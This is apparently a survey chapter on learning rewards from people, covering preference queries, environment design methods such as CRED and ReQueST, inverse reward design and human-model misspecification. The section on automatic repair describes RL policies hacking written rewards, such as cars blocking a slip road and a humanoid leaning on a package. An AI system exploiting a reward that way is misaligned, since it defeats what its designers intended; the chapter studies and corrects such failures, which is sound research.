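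Here the learner relies heavily on its model of the expert. A person who finds the way blocked might wait at the wall nearest the coin or walk back to the start. The learner would then conclude that she values the square where she stopped, because under its model she would stay there only if she valued it.

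## Building scenarios for people to compare

Some people know what they want from a robot but can't show it. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, mention controlling robot arms with many joints and driving aggressively as tasks that are difficult to demonstrate. Answering a preference query is easier for the person, who only has to watch two behaviours and pick the better one. The designer also has more to choose than with a demonstration, selecting both behaviours as well as the environment they take place in.

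### What one answer can reveal

These methods usually describe a behaviour A by a list of features Φ(A), such as how far a delivery robot travels on asphalt. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, w·Φ(A), and the learner has to find the weights w. With two behaviours on offer, the softmax formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B \mid w) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\, w\cdot(\Phi(A) - \Phi(B))\big)}$$

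The answer depends only on the difference between the two lists of features, and the environment limits which differences the designer can show.

In the coin maze, for example, when the coin lies on the exit, every walk reaches both or neither. Someone who wants the coin and someone who wants the exit would then give the same answer about any pair of walks. As with demonstrations, the designer has to move the coin off the exit before asking for comparisons.

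An environment may also offer only options that differ very little. Suppose a customer is equally likely to mind asphalt, with a weight of −1 per kilometre, or not to care, and β is 1. If two routes differ only by 100 metres of asphalt, a customer who minds picks the one with less asphalt 52% of the time, and one who doesn't care picks it 50% of the time. The answer gives about 0.0005 bits of information about whether the customer minds asphalt. If the routes differ by three kilometres of asphalt, it gives 0.21 bits, more than 400 times as much.

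These figures are the mutual information between the answer q and the weights, which is the expected information gain with an answer in place of a run:

$$I(w; q) = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w)\big]$$

The answer to a two-way question gives at most 1 bit of information. To get close to 1 bit, the designer needs a pair of behaviours where one scores much higher under half of the candidate rewards and the other scores much higher under the rest. A given environment may not contain such a pair.

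A fixed environment limits demonstrations more than it limits comparisons, because a demonstration shows only what the person would choose to do. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' maze with three goals, the expert always walks to the nearest one, but a designer could show routes to the other two and ask which is better.

Short clips can even distinguish between preferences that produce identical behaviour. In the two-room building with a working door, someone who likes room B behaves the same way as someone who likes pressing the button for B. Suppose each of them compares two clips that start in room A and end right after one press, "switch" in one clip and "stay" in the other. Neither clip shows any time in B, so the first person has no reason to prefer either, while the second picks "switch" 71% of the time. This works only if the first person judges just what the clips show, because she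 will also favour "switch" if she thinks about where it leads.

### Questions that people can answer

Sadigh and colleagues applied preference queries to driving, using a system that synthesised pairs of continuous trajectories in environments with other moving agents. They chose the queries actively because the learned reward "strongly depends on what environments and trajectories were experienced". The system learned the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose queries actively or did not synthesise them. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) also used pairs of driving trajectories, with both trajectories in a pair sharing the same environment, defined as an initial state. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning* (2018) noted that synthesising queries directly from a continuous space can be quite inefficient.

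Sadigh and colleagues picked the question they expected to remove the most volume from the space of weights. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) found a serious flaw in this objective. After each answer, the method multiplies the probability of each candidate reward by the chance that a person with that reward would give that answer. The objective counts the total drop in probability as volume removed. If the two behaviours in a question are identical, everyone answers at random and every candidate's probability halves. The objective scores this as half the volume removed, although the candidates' relative probabilities have not changed. Bıyık and colleagues prove that no question can score higher. The method had worked in practice because the search tended to settle on other questions that were only locally best.

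Mutual information gives the identical pair a score of zero. It also favours questions that are easy to answer, because its second term subtracts the person's uncertainty about the answer. In Bıyık and colleagues' example, a household robot must learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed up to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be ideal. Asking whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better splits the range in half, but the two speeds are hard to tell apart. If each metre per second away from the ideal lowers the reward by 1 and β is 1, a person whose ideal is 8 gives the right answer only 55% of the time.

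Bıyık and colleagues also let simulated users answer "about equal", which reduced the number of wrong answers. To avoid asking too many questions, they subtract a penalty from each question's mutual information and stop when even the best question has a negative score.

They compared the two objectives with 15 people in simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each objective, in random order and without knowing which objective a question came from. In every task, participants found the mutual-information questions easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. But the method uses the softmax model to estimate how easy a question is, so its estimates can be wrong for people who do not fit that model.

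### Inventing situations that rarely occur

Even a well-chosen pair of driving trajectories may come from an ordinary situation. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that instead generates unusual situations for a person to judge. Its example is the trolley problem, in which a train conductor can divert the train from one group of people to another. A consequentialist wants to minimise the number of people harmed, while a deontologist objects to actively diverting the train towards someone. The two agree whenever one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it. If the training data contain only such cases, the learner cannot tell the two rewards apart, just as it can't when the coin lies on the exit. It needs a case with people on both tracks and more of them on the current one.

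ReQueST first uses trajectories from random policies to learn a model of which starting states are likely and what follows each action. It then searches this model for trajectories that would be useful to label. Some maximise the disagreement among several copies of the learned reward. Some have a very high predicted reward, which can expose behaviour that the learned reward wrongly scores as good, and some have a very low one, which adds unsafe examples. Others differ as much as possible from earlier trajectories. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe instead of comparing pairs of trajectories, although Reddy and colleagues note that ReQueST could use pairwise comparisons.

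The search also rewards realism. If J(τ) is how useful a trajectory τ would be and p(τ) is its probability under the learned model, ReQueST maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

When λ is zero, the result may make no sense to the user. When λ is high, the search stays close to ordinary situations and may miss the informative ones.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, the learned reward detected every unsafe state, and the resulting agent never entered one. The baselines detected none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. All the users were simulated, so the experiments don't show whether people can understand the invented situations. The tests also kept the dynamics fixed and changed only where the agent started.

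### Searching over environments and pairs

CRED, short for counterfactual reasoning and environment design, searches for the environment and the pair of behaviours together. In Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, the best question is the solution to

$$\max_{\theta}\ \max_{(A,B)\,\in\,\Xi(\theta)} I(w; q \mid A, B, \theta)$$

where θ describes the environment and Ξ(θ) is the set of pairs possible in it. Earlier methods typically kept θ fixed, which can never give a better question than also searching over θ. Tung and colleagues adapt the idea from Kleine Buening and colleagues' work on demonstrations.

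The inner search looks for a good pair in a given environment. It samples many weight vectors from the posterior and keeps a few that point in very different directions. For each one, it plans what the robot would do if those were the true weights. It calculates the mutual information for every pair of plans and returns the pair with the highest value. Suppose one sampled customer hates grass and another hates long routes. On a map with a shortcut across a lawn, the robot would take different routes for them, and a person's choice would be informative. Without grass, both customers might get the same route, which would make the question useless.

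The outer search looks for the map with the short cut. Scoring a single map requires solving several planning problems, and there is usually no gradient to guide improvements. CRED therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts the score of each untried environment and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. CRED adds a bonus for uncertainty to each predicted score and next tries the environment with the highest total. After a set number of trials, it shows the person the best pair it has found.

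Tung and colleagues tested CRED in three simulated domains.

| Domain | Features of the reward | What the search can change |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game | Vertical speed and horizontal position | Wind power |
| Robot arm carrying coffee over a table | Objects it passes over and path length | Positions of the objects |
| Delivery robot on a street map | Path length and types of terrain | Surfaces of the streets |

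Wind changes the dynamics. The other two changes leave the robot's possible movements much the same but alter what it passes over, like moving the coin instead of the walls.

Bayesian optimisation works poorly when there are too many variables. An earlier version of CRED, in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025), used a grid of 225 squares, each with its own terrain. Tung et al. trained a neural network to compress each map into fewer numbers, then searched over those. The 2026 version does the same for the table, compressing the positions of seven objects into 20 numbers. On a small street network with 36 adjustable properties, however, searching over the properties directly worked better.

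Computation is the main limitation that Tung and colleagues acknowledge. If the outer search tried 20 environments and the inner search planned for 10 customers in each, a single question would require solving 200 planning problems.

### Results with simulated users

For each domain, Tung and colleagues simulated ten users with very different weights. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a wide range of possible features. CRED's final correlation was 0.998 in Lunar Lander, 0.979 on the table and 0.906 on the street map. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions in Lunar Lander and within 10 on the table. Learning on the street map took longer, around 16 questions, and ended below 0.95.

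One baseline selected its pairs from random trajectories in a fixed environment. Another planned for the average of the posterior and added random variations, in the style of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method. CRED ended with higher accuracy than both in every domain. The average-based method levelled off at around 0.6 and found no informative questions after about eight rounds. Its trajectories were all variations on a single plan, so there may have been few meaningful differences between them.

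Tung and colleagues then removed one part of CRED at a time. Without environment design, or without planning for different sampled customers, the learner was slower or less accurate in every domain. They also replaced the outer search with domain randomisation, drawing as many random environments as Bayesian optimisation had tried. CRED did better than the randomised methods in all but one case. On the street map, random trajectories in random environments did about as well as CRED. These trajectories did not have to reach the delivery address, so they could combine features in more varied ways than sensible routes.

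### Twenty-five people and a preset preference

Tung and colleagues next tested the table and street tasks with 25 people recruited on a university campus. Each participant used three methods and answered six questions per task. The table below gives the median results. Workload scores come from the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire, and ease is rated from 1 to 7.

| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Average-based planning |
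|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation on the table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation on the street map | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing (higher is better) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantages were statistically significant, except over random trajectories in the table task. Tung and colleagues mention a few outliers in that task, possibly from people who did not follow the instructions. Participants also found the random trajectories harder to interpret, which had not affected the simulated users. Trajectories with more varied features can lose their advantage if people can't interpret them.

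Tung and colleagues told participants to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, so that there would be a correct reward to compare with the learned one. The study therefore shows how well people can communicate a preference they were given, rather than one of their own. Someone who has never thought about asphalt may hesitate more, or change her mind once she sees the routes.

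Even the correct reward was partly the researchers' choice. On the street map, they set the penalty for asphalt at 2.5 times the penalty for grass, but told participants only that grass might be less energy efficient. A participant who disliked grass more than the researchers assumed would have lowered the correlation without making a mistake.

The study also can't isolate the effect of environment design, because CRED differed from the random method both in how it chose environments and in how it produced trajectories. A version that showed sensible trajectories in random environments would have separated the two effects, but Tung and colleagues tested that version only on simulated users.

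### When chosen questions did no better than random ones

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) represents the reward with a neural network instead of a short list of weights. Tracking uncertainty about thousands of network parameters takes a lot of computation, so the paper's method, PreferenceEKF, tracks it in only 200 dimensions. PreferenceEKF uses mutual information to select questions from a fixed pool of clip pairs and does not design environments.

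Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks. They ran each method once with chosen questions and once with random ones, and measured how well it predicted answers to new questions. With simulated answers, choosing the questions clearly helped three of the five methods. PreferenceEKF was among the most accurate overall, but its gain from choosing questions was small and not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The remaining method, based on dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), did not improve.

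Zhou and Biyik then used answers that other researchers had collected from human crowdworkers. Averaged over all 12 tasks, none of the five methods did better with chosen questions than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. This result is in the paper's appendix.

Zhou and Biyik think the likely cause is that the answers came from many people with different preferences, while their method assumes a single person. Suppose half the annotators want the coin and half want the exit. A learner that assumes one consistent person gets contradictory answers and may keep returning to the same question because it still can't predict the response. Random selection would use more of its questions on matters where the annotators agree. Zhou and Biyik did not test this explanation, for example by learning from one annotator at a time.

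The model of human error may also have contributed. The simulated answers came from the same softmax formula that the learner assumed, and roughly 5 to 15% of them were wrong. If real annotators make different kinds of mistakes, a question that is easy according to the formula may be hard for them, and the calculated mutual information will be misleading.

The fixed pool is another limitation, since a learner can't select a pair that nobody has recorded. But this can't be the whole explanation, because three methods did benefit from choosing pairs in the experiments with simulated answers, where the pool was also fixed.

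The benefit of choosing questions was also not very robust with simulated answers. PreferenceEKF gained nothing from it when Zhou and Biyik selected questions by how much the sampled networks disagreed or by how unpredictable the answer was.

The two papers' human studies differ in too many ways to tell which factor matters most to their results. Tung and colleagues gave every participant the same preference, used a handful of known features and built new environments for the questions. Zhou and Biyik's annotators may have disagreed with one another, and their learner had to infer the reward from existing clips with a neural network. In a more direct test, people would express their own preferences and the learner would learn from each person separately. Half of each person's questions would come from environments CRED selected and half from random ones, and the same planner would produce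 the behaviours in both.

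## Finding environments that expose a badly written reward

Engineers often write a reward function instead of collecting demonstrations or comparisons, and they rarely get it right the first time. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined how researchers chose their rewards for self-driving cars. The teams behind eight publications described their process, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily.

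An engineer who tests a reward by trial and error checks it only in the environments she happens to try. In the original coin maze, a reward for reaching the exit would pass every test even if she wanted the agent to get the coin.

### A written reward as evidence

Alice, the engineer who never thought of lava, wrote a reward that worked on grass and dirt. To infer what she wants from it, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to write rewards that make the robot behave well in the environment she has in mind. They call the inference inverse reward design. Let w be the weights of the intended reward and w̃ the weights she writes. Let φ(w̃, M) be the features, such as squares of grass crossed, that the robot collects on average in environment M when it pursues w̃. The probability of her writing w̃ is then

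$$P(\tilde w \mid w, M) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\phi(\tilde w, M)\big)}{\sum_{v}\exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\phi(v, M)\big)}$$

where the sum runs over every reward v she could have written. This is the Boltzmann formula again, with whole reward functions as the options. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over the intended weights.

On Alice's test grounds, the robot never crosses lava, whatever reward she writes. The weight of lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. This is true even if she wrote a number for lava, because that number didn't affect anything she saw.

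Computing the sum exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward she could have written. One of the paper's approximations avoids this by treating the written reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces in M. Treated this way, a written reward can't reveal anything about the intended reward that demonstrations in M couldn't.

### Avoiding what the designer never tested

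The robot still has to decide what to do when it meets lava. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10 per square. The direct path crosses two squares of it, and a detour reduces the reward by 4. A robot that plans for the average reward values lava at 0 and drives straight through. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a risk-averse planner, which samples rewards from the posterior and picks the path with the highest worst-case reward across those samples. In the worst case the direct path loses 20, so the robot takes the detour.

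They tested this with simulated designers on grids where 5% of the test squares were lava. The risk-averse robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. In a variation, two sensors always agreed during training, but some new squares looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The risk-averse robot went to a target that both sensors agreed on.

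The robot could even avoid lava without a lava detector, using 50 raw measurements of each square. It did much worse when the designer based her reward on the output of a terrain classifier, which sometimes labeled lava as the target.

Worst-case planning also depends on an arbitrary choice of which behaviour counts as zero. Adding a constant to a feature doesn't change which path is best on average, but it can change the worst case. Setting the average training behaviour to zero gave the best results, and it makes the robot fall back on behaviour like that in Alice's tests.

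The main drawback is that the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If the unfamiliar squares were gold, it would take the same detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the robot would have to ask the designer further questions.

### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turns reward writing into a series of such questions. In the paper's example, Alice is building an assistant that buys plane tickets. She adjusts its reward until it picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop, from a list. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the assistant never wrongly picked one, so it buys a cheap overnight flight from the next list.

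Their method keeps the original list and has Alice choose between two reward functions. One leads to buying a $6 overnight flight, the other an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but she prefers the second, so the learner can infer that she dislikes flying overnight. Asking her to compare inferior options can reveal much more than asking for the best one. With ten possible rewards, a perfectly reliable designer can give only ten different answers when asked for her favourite, but up to 3.6 million when asked for a full ranking.

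The method picks the question with the highest expected information gain. It can also fix most of the weights and ask Alice to set only one or two. In tests with simulated designers, as few as five questions with small sets of options led to better choices in new environments than the original method did. Actively chosen questions did better than random ones.

The crucial difference from environment design is that all the questions concern a single environment. In the original coin maze, no choice of rewards would help, and neither would any comparison of walks. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature missing from the training environment, such as lava, and suggest designing environments as a remedy.

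### Proposing the environment where the reward may fail

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, build a system that takes the designer's current reward, proposes a new environment and shows her what the robot would do there. If she dislikes the result, she revises the reward. The system then updates its posterior and proposes another environment.

Suppose Alice wants the robot in the coin maze to get the coin, but she has written a reward for reaching the exit. The system proposes the maze with the coin in a side passage, and Alice watches the robot walk past the coin. She then changes the reward to one for getting the coin. If these two rewards are her only options, her revision shifts the posterior exactly as much as one demonstration in that maze would.

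The system chooses which environments to propose by expected information gain, treating the designer's next reward as the observation. The likely rewards disagree in an informative environment, so the current reward has a good chance of being wrong there, even though the system doesn't search for failures directly. To save computation, the system estimates information gain by assuming that the designer will answer with the intended reward.

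The designer can respond in two ways. In independent mode, she writes a reward for the new environment alone, and the system multiplies the likelihoods of her rewards, as it would for demonstrations from several environments. In joint mode, she revises her reward to work in every environment so far, and each update uses all of them. The joint update treats each revision as new evidence, even though a designer who edits her previous reward partly repeats herself. After four rounds, the first environment has been counted four times, which could make the system overconfident.

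The designer can also add a feature to her reward. If she finds that the robot fails because her reward ignores lighting, she can include lighting, and the system recalculates the posterior from all her earlier rewards. Most methods that learn from demonstrations fix the set of candidate rewards in advance, so they have no comparable way to add a missing feature.

### Simulated designers and fourteen experts

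He and Dragan tested the system on a simulated three-lane road, where a car had to merge into the left lane among two other cars and two traffic cones. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, including speed, steering effort and distance from other cars. There were about 274,000 possible starting arrangements for development and 91,000 for testing.

They compared the system with choosing environments at random and with choosing the most difficult ones, measured by how close the cars and cones were to the merging car. With simulated designers, the system's choices led to lower regret in the test environments than either alternative, in both joint and independent mode (p < 0.05). The average of the posterior also did better than the designer's latest reward, which suggests that earlier versions of a reward are worth keeping.

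The proposed environments also exposed more of the remaining errors. Regret relative to the average in the test environments was higher in the proposed environments than in the random or difficult ones. Some of the useful environments looked easy. On one road with only two other cars, the current reward led to a crash.

For the second study, He and Dragan recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution. After practising with the features for ten minutes, the experts designed rewards over four rounds with each of the three methods, from three random starting points, for a total of 36 designs. There was no true reward to compare these with, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, which covered collisions, speeding, leaving the road and similar faults. Rewards designed with the system's environments led to the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated the car's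 behaviour as worse in the system's environments than in the difficult ones, which is the desired result because the system searches for failures.

In several of the environments that the experts rated worst, the car broke none of the seven rules, though it sometimes narrowly avoided a collision. A search for rule violations would have missed these cases. Searching with the difficulty measure kept turning up similar crowded roads whose problems the designer had probably already fixed.

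The comparison favoured the system in one respect. The test roads placed the other cars within a narrower range than the development roads did, so development probably covered most situations the car would meet. He and Dragan warn that a robot can still fail unexpectedly if deployment differs drastically from development. They consider obtaining a realistic distribution of environments an open problem, and in their own environments the other cars sometimes ran into cones.

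The system also has no formal guarantee of finding edge cases. It looks only one round ahead and compares a random sample of 64 environments, so it can easily miss a rare edge case.

Computation is the third limit. With 500 sampled rewards for each of 64 environments, one proposal requires about 32,000 plans. This took around four minutes because the driving simulator could plan for hundreds of cars at once. If each plan took an hour of reinforcement learning, one proposal would take more than three and a half years on one machine. He and Dragan call the straightforward combination of their method with reinforcement learning intractable.

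### Revising a reward or demonstrating the task

None of this helps if people find rewards too hard to revise. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) studied how much effort reward design takes in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Participants recruited online used sliders to set a reward's weights and watched the resulting path. In one condition, they wrote a separate reward for each environment, as in He and Dragan's independent mode. In the other, they had to find a single reward that worked in all the environments, where fixing one path often spoils another.

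Thirty people did this for a grid and 60 for a robot arm. Designing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. The benefit was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. The time saving was significant with five environments but not with three, seven or nine.

Participants took longer to write rewards for environments where few rewards produced the right path, but those rewards worked better in other environments. This makes sense, since an environment where almost any reward produces the right path is easy to write for but rules out very few rewards. A system that proposes only the most informative environments may therefore give the designer the hardest ones to write for.

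Neither Ratner and colleagues nor He and Dragan compared writing a reward with giving demonstrations. Ratner and colleagues showed participants the intended path and asked them to reproduce it using sliders. The learner could have used that path as a demonstration instead.

Someone who can easily perform a task will probably find demonstrating it easier than revising the reward, since one run is enough and she doesn't need to know what any weight does. Revising the reward, like answering preference queries, suits tasks that she can judge but not perform. It also makes sense when an existing reward fails only occasionally. But she needs to see the effect of each change quickly, so sliders for the weights work well when a planner responds at once and much less well when every change requires training a new policy.

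### Automatic repair and language models

More recent work leaves less of the revision to the designer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the written reward and learns a correction to add to it. In one task, the written reward increases with average speed on a motorway, so self-driving cars learn to block the slip road and keep other vehicles out. The method pairs runs from the resulting policy with runs from a reference policy, which can be mediocre, and collects judgements of which run in each pair is better. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction mainly lowers the worse run's reward instead of raising the better run's.

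On four tasks known for such failures, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch. All the preferences were simulated. In an insulin-dosing task, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse, so the repair had not fixed every fault.

Language models can also write the reward as code. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) have GPT-5 write several candidate rewards from an instruction, train a policy on each, watch videos of the results and revise the code. An earlier system, Eureka, revises its code from numerical statistics alone. When the instruction was to push a package gently, Eureka's reward led a simulated humanoid to throw it.

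The visual feedback caught errors of this kind. In one run, the humanoid learned within two rounds to deliver the package every time, but it did so by leaning on the package with its torso. GPT-5 detected this and rewrote the reward so that progress counted only with both hands on the package. Over the run, the score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68. Across four humanoid tasks, the average score was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, although Eureka completed the tasks slightly more often. Another language model, GPT-4.1, gave these scores, so they don't show whether people would agree.

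Neither method changes the environment to look for hidden faults in the reward. Lee and colleagues select one best reward and do not record which other rewards would have produced the same videos. GPT-5 could replace the designer in He and Dragan's loop, which would make revisions easier, though each would still require training. But it would have only the written instruction to work from, and an instruction to push a package gently doesn't cover what to do if the shortest route crosses someone's flower bed.

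## When people err in the environments built for them

Most of the methods described so far put a person in an unfamiliar situation, because ordinary situations do not distinguish between the candidate rewards. People often make more mistakes in unfamiliar situations. A learner that does not account for the extra mistakes treats them as evidence about what the person wants.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, collected runs from ten people playing Lunar Lander with the landing pad in three places. The players generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways, especially in the two versions where the pad was off-center. The pad's position was the unknown part of the reward, so a learner that assumed these players were experts would tend to place the pad too close to the center.

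### How a mistake becomes evidence

Take the maze with the coin in the side passage and a learner that assumes β = 2. A run to the coin multiplies the odds on R1 (the coin) against R2 (the exit) by 7.39, which adds 2 to the natural logarithm of the odds. A run to the exit subtracts 2. If the person wants the coin and reaches it with probability p, the log-odds move towards the truth by an average of

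$$2p - 2(1-p) = 2(2p - 1)$$

per run. The learner expects p to be 0.88. Suppose the person is more careless than that, with a true β of 0.5, so that p is 0.62. The log-odds still move the right way, by about 0.49 per run, and the learner will find the right reward in the end. But it is overconfident until then. There is a 13% chance that four or fewer of the first ten runs end at the coin, and the learner is then at least 98% sure that she wants the exit. With the correct β, four runs out of ten would have made it only 73% sure.

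Now suppose the person has walked the original maze many times, and in 36% of runs she heads for the exit out of habit, without noticing that the coin has moved. She then reaches the coin in only about 40% of runs (0.64 × 0.62). The log-odds move the wrong way by 0.4 per run, so more data makes the error worse. The table shows the chance that the learner favours the exit even though the person wants the coin.

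| Runs observed | Reaches the coin 62% of the time | Reaches the coin 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 63% |
| 50 | 3% | 90% |

The same habit matters only once the designer separates the coin from the exit, because in the original maze the learner's belief never changes. After that, a mistaken run shifts the log-odds toward the wrong reward by as much as a correct run shifts them toward the right one, so mistakes mislead the learner most in the mazes where correct runs are most informative.

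Active selection can then make an early mistake hard to undo. Before the first run, the regret of the separated maze is 0.5. After two runs to the exit, it is only 0.018, so the regret rule will probably select a maze that separates other candidates and may not test the coin against the exit again. A learner that rotates through the mazes would at least return to this one. The first two runs both end at the exit 14% of the time for the careless person and 36% for the person with the habit.

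### A locked door that nobody noticed

A false belief about the dynamics can be even more misleading than a habit. In the two-room building, the person who likes room B presses the button for B 71% of the time when the door works, and presses at random if she knows the door is locked. If nobody told her about the lock, she would keep pressing the button for B 71% of the time.

Her behaviour in the two buildings now exactly matches that of the woman who just likes pressing that button. The working door and the locked door satisfy the rank condition, so a learner with enough demonstrations will become certain of the wrong reward. In a third building, where an electrician has swapped the buttons' effects, a robot with this reward would keep pressing the old button for B and spend its time in A.

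People can also be wrong about which options they have. If the person in the maze never saw the side passage, her run to the exit is no evidence of how she values the coin, but the learner still multiplies the odds on R2 by 7.39. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that this kind of mismatch can be catastrophic.

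The layout of an environment affects how much a person's false belief distorts the reward a learner infers. Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimate how often they slip, using three grids. Each grid had a goal with an unknown reward above 1, a waypoint worth 1 and patches of lava, and every move had a 30% chance of going in another direction. Someone who thinks she rarely slips will cross dangerous ground to reach the goal when the safe waypoint would be better. A learner that uses the true risk will then overestimate how much she values the goal. The waypoint was in a different place in each grid, and in one grid the error in the inferred reward grew faster with the misjudgement than in the other two.

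One remedy is to infer the person's beliefs along with her reward. Reddy, Dragan and Levine did this in 2018. According to Hong and colleagues' summary of that work, explicitly learning a person's internal model of the dynamics made the learned reward more accurate. In the two-room building, the learner would add another candidate, a person who likes room B and thinks the door works. Like the button-lover, this candidate predicts 71% in both buildings, so the learner would no longer be falsely certain but still couldn't tell which of the two it was watching.

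A practice run could show whether the person likes room B or just the button for it. Once she has tried the door and found it locked, she will press at random if she likes the room, but will keep pressing the button for B 71% of the time if she likes the button. On average, it takes about 30 more presses to favor one explanation over the other by 20 to 1.

Practice may also reduce clumsiness. In another simulation, Hong and colleagues used half-trained Lunar Lander players as demonstrators, and the error in the learned reward was smaller when the players' behaviour was closer to that of a fully trained one. But practice takes up the person's time, and choosing environments carefully was supposed to save that time. Practice is more worthwhile when the person will give several demonstrations in the same altered environment than when each round uses a new one.

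### Any reward fits if any error is possible

Letting the learner infer mistakes as well as rewards leads to a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. A learner that sees policy π can accept any pair for which

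$$p(R) = \pi$$

Every reward can be paired with some planner that produces the human policy π. The simplest such planner produces π whatever the reward is. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward. Using an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever policy a robot then follows, its loss under some reward would be at least half the largest possible.

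Adding environments could resolve Amin and Singh's ambiguity, but not the ambiguity that arises when we don't know how well a person plans. Someone who wants the coin and plans well will walk to it wherever the designer puts it, and so will someone who hates the coin and reliably does the worst thing for herself. In general, any planner and reward that fit the behaviour still fit it when both are reversed.

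A learner that prefers simple explanations of a person's behavior may still choose an absurd one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward, and find that some absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the planner ignores the reward, which is zero everywhere. In another, a planner that looks only one step ahead pursues a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does. Each pair takes only a description of the person's policy and a few extra lines of code. No pair can be much shorter than the description of the policy, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy.

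An accurate account of a person is probably much longer, because it must include the size of each bias in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

One half of this argument is stronger than the other. The proof that absurd pairs are simple requires only a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, while the claim that accurate accounts are long is a conjecture supported by examples. But the problem of the opposite reward doesn't depend on that conjecture, because adding two minus signs barely lengthens a program. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish what a person wants from what she hates.

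Practical methods avoid the problem by assuming something about the planner. The Boltzmann formula with a positive β, for instance, assumes that people tend to choose what is better for them. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because no amount of observed behaviour can establish it. The person with the habit reaches the coin on 40% of runs, which fits R2 with β = 0.4 and R1 with β = −0.4 equally well. A learner that assumes a positive β will therefore wrongly choose R2.

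### Which wrong models still give the right answer

No model of people is exactly right, so designers need to know which errors they can tolerate. Skalse and Abate (2022) analyzed this question for unlimited data in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The learner assumes a model f, but the person actually behaves according to g. The learner then infers a reward that would produce the observed policy under f. The wrong model is tolerable if that reward always has the same optimal policies as the intended one. A stricter standard requires the two rewards to rank all policies the same way.

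| Model the learner assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximises reward plus entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann model thus allows for much more error than the assumption of perfect choices. It still works for the careless person, who reaches the coin 62% of the time, because the coin is her most likely choice, but it fails for the person with the habit, whose most likely choice is the exit. The condition must hold in every state, so one confusing junction is enough to violate it.

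Even when the condition holds everywhere, the learner can misjudge how strongly the person prefers one thing to another. Suppose she values a coin at 1, a bottle of water at 0.5 and the exit at 0. In a familiar maze she chooses between the water and the exit with β = 2, and the learner correctly infers a gap of 0.5. In a strange maze she chooses between the coin and the water, and her β falls to 0.5. The learner still assumes 2, so it infers a gap of only 0.125 and values the coin at 0.625. It ranks all three correctly, but if the coin is three steps further away than the water and the discount factor is 0.9, a robot using these values will fetch the water when she would want the coin.

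Fitting a separate β for each maze would help, but a single choice reveals only β multiplied by the reward gap. The designer also needs a comparison, such as a junction in the strange maze that again offers water or the exit. If her preference there looks a quarter as strong as before, her β has fallen to a quarter, and the learner can correct its estimate for the coin. This works if carelessness affects the whole maze equally, but not if a habit affects only the route to the old exit.

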